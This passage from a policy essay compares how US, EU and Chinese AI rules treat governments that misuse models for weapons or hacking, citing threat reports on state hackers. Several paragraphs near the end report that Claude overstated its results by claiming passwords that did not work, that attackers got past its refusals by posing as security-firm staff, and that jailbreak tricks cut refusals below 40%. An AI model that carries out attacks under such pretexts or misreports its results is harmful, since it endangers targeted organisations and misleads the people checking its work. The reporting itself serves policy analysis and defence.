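National security systems were exempt from the civilian guidelines but still subject to other rules. In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that committed the government to developing safeguards for its own use of AI. In the same memorandum, he directed the U.S. AI Safety Institute to write separate guidance for developers on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models.

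A framework published with the memorandum prohibited some uses of AI by national security agencies. They could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove human control from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before an attack only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Other prohibitions concerned discrimination, inferring people's emotions, and intelligence reports based only on AI output without adequate warnings.

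The framework's prohibited uses did not include developing a weapon of mass destruction or writing malicious code. The drafters may have thought a ban unnecessary for biological and chemical weapons because other laws and treaties already prohibit them. That does not explain the omission of malicious code, since the United States openly maintains a military cyber command. The framework restricted the government mainly where AI threatened Americans' rights or human control over force, and did not restrict its ordinary offensive operations.

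Civilian agencies follow AI rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal administration. Its memoranda on agencies' use of AI, issued in March 2024 under President Biden and in April 2025 under President Trump, both exclude AI that is a component of a national security system. OMB's requirements therefore apply to a program that assesses claims for veterans' benefits but not to one that selects targets for an intelligence satellite.

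NSM-25 outlasted Executive Order 14110 by more than sixteen months. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, NSPM-11 directs OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for national security systems, to issue a new policy on AI in those systems. The Secretary of War and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to allow quick adoption of advanced models.

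In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz say the memorandum speeds up AI adoption and revokes some of Biden's restrictions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is more critical, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11's commitments to constitutional rights and privacy law are only nominal. The strength of that criticism depends partly on the policy that OMB and the committee write. The change matters less for weapons misuse than for surveillance because the old framework contained little about the government's own weapons work.

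### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The government's use of AI also depends on the conditions that companies attach to their products. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the administration has called the Defense Department since September 2025, decided that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already supplied the military but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a designation that restricts military contractors' use of its products.

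Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate statute. Meanwhile, the administration also addressed contracts through general policy. EPIC notes that NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to adapt their contracts and policies to faster adoption of AI.

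The dispute shows that the government would like to define its own acceptable use of models as "any lawful use", under which American law sets the limit and the developer has no say. American law prohibits biological weapons, but it permits the government to design nuclear weapons and carry out military cyber operations. Neither of the disputed uses involved CBRN weapons, so the dispute is not evidence that the US military wanted a model's help with them.

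### California and New York

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, relies on the same idea of lawfulness. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include those in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, or conducts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

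The statute does not specify who must be responsible for the harm, so help for a terrorist and help for a foreign government's laboratory both count if the harm is large enough. However, the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

SB 53's own-government carve-out is unusual because California wrote it for the benefit of the federal government. It covers neither foreign governments nor California's own agencies. If a federal laboratory uses a model in authorised work on nuclear warheads, the developer need not treat this as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The exclusion does not apply if a foreign government's laboratory uses the same model for the same purpose. It also does not cover a federal employee who secretly makes a nerve agent, because that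 would not be lawful.

The cyber part of the definition has a different gap. It applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a foreign officer supervises each step may fall outside it. The same limit applies whatever the supervisor's nationality or employer, so an attack that a criminal supervised equally closely may also fall outside the definition.

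New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" to include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, with no exception for federal activity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. If New York adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, it will also adopt the exception for federal activity.

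### The 2026 executive order on frontier models

The main federal measure of 2026 on dangerous models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It concerns cyber capabilities and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company that takes part can ask whether its model is likely to qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. The early access is meant to strengthen the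 security of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service describes the result as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight.

The order makes the Committee on National Security Systems responsible for defending national security systems, the Secretary of War for the military's information systems, and CISA for those of civilian agencies. These defensive duties do not limit the attacks that the military or the intelligence agencies may carry out with AI.

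Under the order, the NSA judges which models are dangerous and may receive them before almost anyone else, while it also spies on foreign networks. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so they can be repaired will find flaws in a foreign ministry's software just as well. The order calls for confidentiality and "use" requirements on early access, so the companies and the government could agree to limit that access to defensive testing, but the order does not require them to.

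The wording of Section 4 is broader than its title, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", which suggests a concern only with non-state actors. The section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of "anyone" who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally, mainly under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. American prosecutors have long applied such laws to foreign officials, whom American courts can treat as criminals even if they acted on orders. In 2014, for example, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.

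The main US computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by US law enforcement or intelligence agencies. If a lawfully authorised American officer and a foreign officer used the same model to break into each other's government networks, only the foreign officer could be prosecuted under this statute.

### Controlling access by nationality

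On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic a letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models at the time. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them.

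The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, but journalists soon obtained it. Kim (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, wrote that the Commerce Secretary was concerned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. None of the American measures from 2025 or 2026 described above identifies foreign states as the danger so directly.

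The restriction was far broader than the stated concern. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a limited group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter barred all foreign nationals, meaning anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and organisations incorporated abroad. It also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

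A nationality test is a crude measure against misuse. A Canadian nurse lost access along with a Russian intelligence officer, while the licence requirement did not affect an American extremist. Whether a ban covers all foreigners or only those from hostile countries, a company would need to verify everyone's identity for it to work, because an officer who can pose as a Canadian can probably also pose as an American. This weakens the argument that the broader ban is needed to stop intelligence officers from posing as customers from friendly countries.

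Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for everyone to make sure that it complied, so a measure directed at foreigners also cut off Americans. By the end of June the department had authorised the release of the models to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. Their access depended on government approval of the particular customer, a much narrower criterion than American nationality.

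The legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that ordinary use of a chatbot is not a release. The customer receives answers without seeing the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

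The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This is a persuasive objection to restricting customers in the United States, but it does not help foreign employees who handle the weights themselves, since the essay accepts that access to weights probably is a release.

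The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Ending the eighteen-day restriction restored foreign access but did not settle whether the government may impose such a ban again.

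## China's focus on terrorists and criminals, and its separate rules for the military

States fall outside the weapons provisions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mainly because of how it describes the threat. TC260 mentions amateurs, extremists and terrorists as people who might use AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction, but it mentions no governments. The framework has no clause exempting the army or the intelligence services, but several Chinese laws leave military matters to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces.

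TC260 updates the framework every year. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, discussed version 3.0 in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* on 23 September 2026. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 therefore show how official thinking developed up to 2025, but may not reflect it now.

### The weapons passage in versions 1.0 and 2.0

In version 1.0, TC260 put weapons under the heading "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", meaning things with both civilian and military uses. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the ability "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. "Non-experts" refers to people's skills, not their employer, so it would include an official who knows no chemistry but has been told by their government to start a poison gas programme, and exclude an experienced chemist whether they worked for a state laboratory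 or a terrorist group.

In version 2.0, the drafters described the misusers by their motives instead. The new heading is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here, "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches people who should not have it, whereas in AI safety it usually means that an AI system escapes human control. The passage that Jiang quotes explains how this could happen. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the basic science of these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while composing an answer. Extremists or terrorists could exploit these abilities to learn how to build the weapons, and could then use them.

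English versions of the passage differ slightly. Jiang has "extremists or terrorists", while Sheehan and Singer quote "extremist groups and terrorists". The Chinese term is probably *jiduan shili*, literally "extreme forces", which also appears in Chinese diplomacy. None of these translations covers a state laboratory.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse weapons knowledge | "Non-experts" | Extremist groups and terrorists |
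| What is at stake | National security, the economy and public health | Existing control regimes, and peace and security in all regions |
| Training data | Exclude sensitive data on these weapons | The same |
| Who might misuse AI for cyberattacks | Nobody named | Criminals who train "malicious models" |

The concern about "existing control regimes" may explain why the drafters focused on terrorists. In the Tsinghua collection by Lu and colleagues, the doctoral researcher Zheng Lefeng describes how the nuclear regime restrains terrorists even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly binds states. Governments guard nuclear materials, control exports and are responsible for the laboratories, companies and individuals on their territory, so a terrorist group has to get past a government's controls first. Zheng doubts that the same approach would work for AI, because advanced models, computing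 power and data are widely available in civilian life. Customs officers can't intercept a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent.

On this view, terrorists deserve special mention because AI offers them a way around the controls, whereas states with weapons programmes never needed one. The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, which some states may legally possess, than for chemical and biological ones. A government that secretly makes nerve agents also undermines the controls, and an AI model might let it do without the foreign specialists whose recruitment could expose the programme.

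### Safeguards that apply regardless of the user

The recommended countermeasures apply more broadly than the threat description. Both versions advise developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This filtering affects a Chinese army chemist as much as a terrorist. TC260's summary table in version 1.0 linked the measure to data problems, such as leaks and improper content, rather than to weapons misuse. Sheehan and Singer present the filtering as one of version 2.0's measures against the weapons risk.

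Filtering training data addresses only part of the risk that version 2.0 describes. A model trained without information about nerve agents may still retrieve articles about them from libraries and websites, and its developer cannot remove those articles. An army can also train a model on its own data.

Version 1.0 recommends countering weapons misuse by removing features that users might abuse and getting better at tracing the "end use" of AI systems. Neither measure depends on whether the user works for a state. "End use" is a term from export control, and TC260 also tells anyone who provides models abroad to comply with export control requirements.

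China's Export Control Law of 2020 restricts exports to foreign governments as well as to terrorists. Exporters need a licence even for items that are not on a control list if they know, or should know, that the items might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Terrorist use is a separate ground for requiring a licence, so the rule on weapons cannot be limited to terrorists. The law covers technology and services as well as goods, and could plausibly apply to an AI model. If it does, a Chinese company would need permission to supply a model to a foreign missile programme. The export rules would not apply if the company supplied China's own missile programme, because nothing would leave the country. Like the American approach, this treats foreign governments as a danger and the country's own government as a customer.

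Export rules do little to control models whose weights anyone can download. Version 2.0 recommends only that developers and others assess more carefully how security flaws spread from open models, a recommendation Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but Concordia AI concluded in October that they would not end the release of open-weight models. A foreign army can therefore still download a Chinese model, and the developer cannot trace its end use.

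### Criminals as hackers, foreign states as unreliable suppliers

In version 1.0's passage on cyberattacks, TC260 names no attacker. It lists activities such as finding and exploiting software flaws, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails, all of which either a criminal gang or a military cyber command could do. The passage on dual-use technologies adds "cyber weapons" that automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. By contrast, the sentence Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 is about criminals, who will find it easier to train their own malicious models using open-source ones.

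In the summary table of version 1.0, TC260's measure against cyberattacks is to protect a model from interference and tampering while it is running. This helps the company that operates the model, but not a hospital whose network someone attacks with the model's help.

Foreign states do appear elsewhere in version 1.0. TC260 complains that "certain countries" may use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. This almost certainly refers to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In a passage on "cognitive warfare", the committee also mentions the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and endanger their sovereignty. It does not say who would do this, but governments are the obvious candidates.

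The drafters were therefore willing to allude to hostile governments, though not as hackers. They almost certainly knew about state hacking. China's computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) organised the work on version 2.0, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In December 2024, nine months before the release, the centre publicly said that a suspected US intelligence agency had attacked two Chinese technology organisations. Perhaps the drafters thought that accusations against foreign governments belonged in such notices and not in technical advice for developers. They may also have focused on criminals because a Chinese AI company is much more likely to catch a local fraudster than an American spy.

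Chinese tests of AI models have also considered unskilled attackers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts and that 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

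These figures are good evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about what the models could do for a military unit, whose members can already write attack code and would want help with harder tasks. PACEbench, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions, is more useful for judging that because a model has to find its way through several connected computers, combine different flaws and get past real defences. None of the seven models tested in 2025 could bypass defences such as web application firewalls, but newer models are far more capable.

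### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the meaning of "extreme forces"

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China presented in October 2023, has more political weight than the framework because it is a statement by the central government to other countries. In it, the Chinese government calls for joint efforts to prevent and combat the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups. The military law scholar Li Qiang (not the premier of the same name) quotes this sentence in the Tsinghua collection.

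In the Initiative, the Chinese government asks all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible when they develop and use AI for military purposes. It treats military AI as a legitimate activity that calls for restraint, and speaks of "combating" only terrorists, extremists and criminals. It also opposes the use of AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, but it does not expressly object to states using AI for help with weapons or hacking.

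China followed the Initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference says the plan's safety proposals are detailed but its implementation remains unclear. The plan does not appear to repeat the list of terrorists, extreme forces and criminals, but Li considers it part of China's effort against misuse by non-state actors, citing its proposal to share information about threats.

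The term "extreme forces" has a political history. Chinese officials commonly speak of the "three forces" of terrorism, separatism and extremism, and often call the last "religious extremist forces". In the Shanghai Convention of 2001, China, Russia and four Central Asian states defined extremism as using violence to seize or keep power, to change a state's constitutional order or to attack public security. China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 does not require violence and includes inciting hatred or discrimination, by distorting religious teachings or by other means. Regulations that the Xinjiang region adopted in 2017 go further, treating face-covering robes and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism.

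The term is therefore both broader and narrower than a foreign reader might expect. Chinese officials could apply it to a peaceful Uyghur activist with no interest in weapons, but they would not normally apply it to another country's defence ministry. They call hostile governments and the organisations that work with them "hostile forces" (*didui shili*). The Initiative could have used that phrase to include foreign intelligence services, but it would have been awkward in a document that asks the same governments to cooperate.

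Chinese authors also use "non-state actor" in different senses. Li Qiang's definition covers companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as armed groups and loose networks of hackers. Li also writes that non-state actors can almost never use advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, that includes Alibaba and Tencent, whose safety measures Li cites as good practice. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University objects to a simple division between states and non-state actors, because models, data, staff and cloud services move between the two. These are academic views, but they show that some Chinese experts see problems with the official categories.

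### What the law leaves to the Central Military Commission

Chinese legislators usually deal with the military in a short clause near the end of a law. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law (2016 numbering) leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules by the Central Military Commission (CMC). Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law requires the CMC to write rules on protecting military data and base them on that law. The Biosecurity Law, also in force since 2021, leaves the CMC to write rules for the biosecurity activities of the army and the armed police, but these need only follow the law's principles.

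These clauses are carve-outs only for China's own forces. They change who makes the rules without necessarily removing them. The Biosecurity Law, for instance, prohibits developing, producing, possessing and using biological weapons. The Central Military Commission could hardly follow the law's principles and also let an army laboratory design such a weapon with AI. But outsiders have little chance of checking what the military's rules allow, because many of its regulations are secret.

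None of these clauses is about AI, and China has no general AI law that could include one. Legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the revision creates no new binding obligations for developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks. The State Council, China's civilian government, announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer.

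Two groups of legal scholars have written model AI laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, argued in a separate essay that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. The State Council does not command the armed forces, so it could stop a project at Alibaba but probably not one at a military research institute, unless the law gave the CMC a matching duty. If legislators kept to their usual practice, they would leave military AI to the CMC.

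#### Models that nobody offers to the public

The main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator and six other civilian bodies issued in July 2023. Under Article 2, they apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

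An army that builds a model for its own staff therefore needs no military exemption. The measures also don't cover a bank's internal chatbot, or a model that a contractor makes for a weapons laboratory and supplies to nobody else. The Chinese test is simpler than the EU's and excludes more. In the EU, the contractor might have placed the model on the market by delivering it to the laboratory. If soldiers use a public chatbot, its provider still has to follow the Chinese measures.

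Technical standards mostly follow the same pattern. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. In April 2026, TC260 published six priorities for the year, including AI agents, "safety guardrails", human-like interactive services and the grading of AI applications by risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. None of the six is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, although a standard on guardrails could cover refusals of dangerous requests.

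### A shield for state programmes, or a civilian regulator's habits?

Chinese officials may have deliberately worded the description of misuse to exclude their own weapons work. Alternatively, a civilian regulator with no authority over the army may have written about the people it normally deals with.

For the framework, the second explanation is more convincing. The drafters came from research institutes, universities and companies such as Huawei, and worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, labels TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as applying mainly to the private sector. The label is fair, although the framework also advises government departments to assess risks before they use AI and to keep it under human control. The practice of leaving the army to the CMC also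 predates the current concern about AI, since the clause in the Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016.

The framework is also voluntary, so China's own programmes would need little protection from it. If the drafters had wanted to protect only those programmes, they could have followed the American approach by naming foreign governments as misusers and exempting Chinese agencies. Instead, they left out even the foreign intelligence services that China accuses of attacking it.

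The division between civilian and military authority does not fully explain why the rules leave out states and militaries. Xi Jinping chairs both the CMC and the Communist Party commission that oversees the internet regulator, so the leadership could issue common rules. More importantly, the Global AI Governance Initiative came from the Chinese government as a whole rather than a technical committee, and the government can make commitments on behalf of its army. In that document it asked states to be careful with military AI, and it could have added that no state should use AI to develop banned weapons.

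Other Chinese documents define potential misusers less narrowly. A government white paper on arms control from November 2025 warns of growing risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. It also calls for human control of weapons and for ways to manage the risks of military AI. In the same month, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, published a report proposing joint restrictions on AI in sensitive areas related to CBRN weapons and missiles. Such restrictions could bind governments too. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the report, so it is weaker evidence of official thinking than the white paper. But it shows that a forum close to the regulator can discuss these weapons without mentioning only terrorists.

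The framework most plausibly reflects the ordinary work of a civilian regulator, while the Initiative reflects a diplomatic choice. Governments agree more easily about terrorists than about their own arsenals, and China had no reason to make the Initiative harder to accept. The choice also suits Chinese state programmes, but that does not prove China made it to protect them.

Earlier drafts of the framework or the Initiative would provide better evidence. If a draft mentioned states and the CMC or the defence ministry had the reference removed, that would strongly support the idea that the rules protect states deliberately. If no draft ever mentioned them, habit would be the more likely explanation. The CMC's own rules would also help show whether there is a genuine division of labour. A ban on using AI for chemical and biological weapons would suggest that there is, but rules covering only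 secrecy and reliability would suggest that nobody had taken responsibility for the question.

The regulator's behaviour may be easier to observe. Suppose a Chinese AI company discovers that a foreign intelligence service is using its model to plan cyberattacks. If the Cyberspace Administration expects a report and tells the company to close the accounts, then it treats states as misusers in practice, and "terrorists and criminals" is little more than conventional wording. A case where a company refused to help a Chinese security agency with malicious code, and the regulator had to rule on the refusal, would reveal more.

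## Hard cases: state hackers, hired groups and government weapons programmes

The EU, the United States and China describe hostile states differently in their rules, but how a state gets access to a model often matters more than how the rules are worded. A state using a public chatbot faces the same refusals as a terrorist, but it can avoid them by running its own model.

### Five cases under the three regimes

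The table assumes that the model is powerful enough for the misuse rules to apply and that its developer sells it in the relevant jurisdiction. In the fourth case, the ministry is the only customer.

| Case | EU | United States | China | Who must act | Does the safeguard depend on identity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist cell asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen | Yes. Providers must manage CBRN risk | Yes. The NIST draft includes similar threat profiles | Yes. The framework names terrorists | The developer | No. It can refuse anyone |
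| Foreign intelligence officers use a coding model under false accounts | Yes. "Malicious actors" can include states | Yes. The NIST draft names nation states | Not by name. The framework mentions criminals | The developer | Partly. Spies and honest testers make similar requests |
| A state hires a criminal group to hack | Yes, whoever pays | Yes, whoever pays | Yes, as criminals | The developer and the police | Partly, for the same reason |
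| A defence ministry commissions a model only for offensive cyber work | Mostly no. A contractor's position is unsettled | No, if the ministry is American | No. Nobody offers the model to the public | The ministry itself | No outside safeguard exists |
| A state weapons laboratory uses an ordinary subscription | Yes, for the developer. The laboratory's own use may be exempt | Yes for a foreign laboratory. California excludes lawful federal work | Not by name, but general safeguards still apply | The developer | No for blatant requests, yes for ambiguous research |

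Only the EU's answers describe legal duties. Most of the others describe what a developer should do.

All three regimes clearly cover the terrorist cell. A developer can also refuse its request without knowing who sent it, because few legitimate users ask a chatbot how to spread a disease.

Intent is harder to judge from a request about computer code. A spy looking for weaknesses in a company's network may ask the same question as a tester the company has hired. A developer that wants to keep the tester as a customer has to check who is asking or spot suspicious patterns of use.

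The framework does not mention foreign spies, but China's binding rules on public chatbots partly fill this gap. Under Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must act, for example by suspending the service, and must keep records and report to the authorities. The rule applies to any user, but only on services offered to the public in mainland China, so it may not cover a spy who uses a Chinese model from abroad.

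States sometimes hire criminal hackers. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service and two criminal hackers over a breach of at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. Russia denied any official involvement. Whether a state is paying the hackers makes little difference to an AI developer, because they are criminals either way. It matters more when a government hires the group exclusively for its own national security work, because the EU exemption could cover that work.

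The defence ministry's model is the clearest gap, and export controls leave it open if the model never leaves the country.

### How a state can avoid the safeguards

A state can escape refusals and monitoring by training its own model, downloading published weights or obtaining a less restricted version from the developer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a China-based defence researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. Anthropic linked the researcher to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher had also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended the researcher's access to Claude, but it could not cut off access to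 the second model.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant did not affect it. Neither example involves CBRN weapons or a cyberattack, but a developer would face the same limit in cases that did.

A state might also benefit from a model that another company has trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 for such training. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

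Even so, hackers with apparent links to states have repeatedly used American commercial models, presumably because they found them better or more convenient than the alternatives.

### Recorded misuse by state hackers

In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted five groups that they linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, a forum post about the announcement, lists help with deceptive emails among the groups' uses of AI.

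Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more ambitious operation, in which a group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it investigated, closed accounts and notified affected organisations.

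Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage measures effort, so it understates how much the human decisions mattered. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

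The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Monitoring can therefore catch state hackers before anyone knows who they are, although in this case some intrusions had already succeeded.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but published no evidence. The group was well resourced and appeared to have passed its access on to other teams, which would fit either an intelligence service or a contractor. The Chinese government routinely rejects accusations of state hacking and complains that the accusers offer no proof. The complaint is fair here, although companies have good reasons to withhold evidence that would help the next attacker avoid detection.

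#### Russian espionage in 2026

Anthropic gave more reasons for attributing a later campaign to Russia. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. In a separate intrusion, they stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

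One operator spoke Russian, and the targets fitted Russian state interests. Anthropic also found its evidence consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Russia has denied earlier accusations against the SVR.

In July 2026, Microsoft had published its own account of part of the campaign, thefts through hotel internet networks. Microsoft's account makes it more credible that the thefts happened, because two companies observed some of the same activity. It adds less support for the attribution, because Anthropic relied partly on existing reports about the group.

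#### Students, contractors and the problem of attribution

In another case, Anthropic investigated Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations at a Chinese security company. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence and scouted foreign government networks, but it concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. The operators might have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or selling what they found. If they attacked Chinese companies without official approval, the Chinese framework's description of criminal hackers would fit them well.

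Anthropic argues that an attacker's sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a skilled team. Separate threat profiles for criminals and states are therefore less useful for identifying attackers, though they can still help a developer plan its tests. Anthropic partly departs from this view in a case about intelligence on microwave weapons, where it called a user's methods "state-grade" because the research was broad and sophisticated.

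Users' statements about themselves can be better evidence. In an operation against religious groups, one user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Such a statement could be false, but users have little reason to invent it because Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

#### Google and OpenAI

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when attackers were using AI to find targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. The May edition describes a shift towards "industrial-scale" use. The group draws on activity on Google's Gemini models, its own research, and investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant at organisations that hackers have attacked. These investigations can show what happened to the victims, which a developer cannot always see from the user accounts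 on its own service.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware. It is hard to tell from the language alone whether a government was involved. OpenAI also found that attackers increasingly used several companies' models, so attackers banned by one company may just switch to another's.

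The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, mostly cover scams and covert influence, including one on China's "Cyber Special Operations". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage criticism of the United States. The people running them also had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid discovery. These work reports suggest an organisation with supervisors, but propaganda is outside the rules on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

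None of these reports shows how common state misuse is. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives broader figures. Of 832 accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to help move around inside networks they had already entered. These figures do not separate states from criminals. The firm also cautions that more capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

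American developers treat Chinese and Russian military users as violators, but an American agency can buy access under a contract. The developers' reports will therefore list far more hostile foreign agencies than American ones, regardless of how much each side actually uses AI for offensive purposes.

### Government laboratories with ordinary subscriptions

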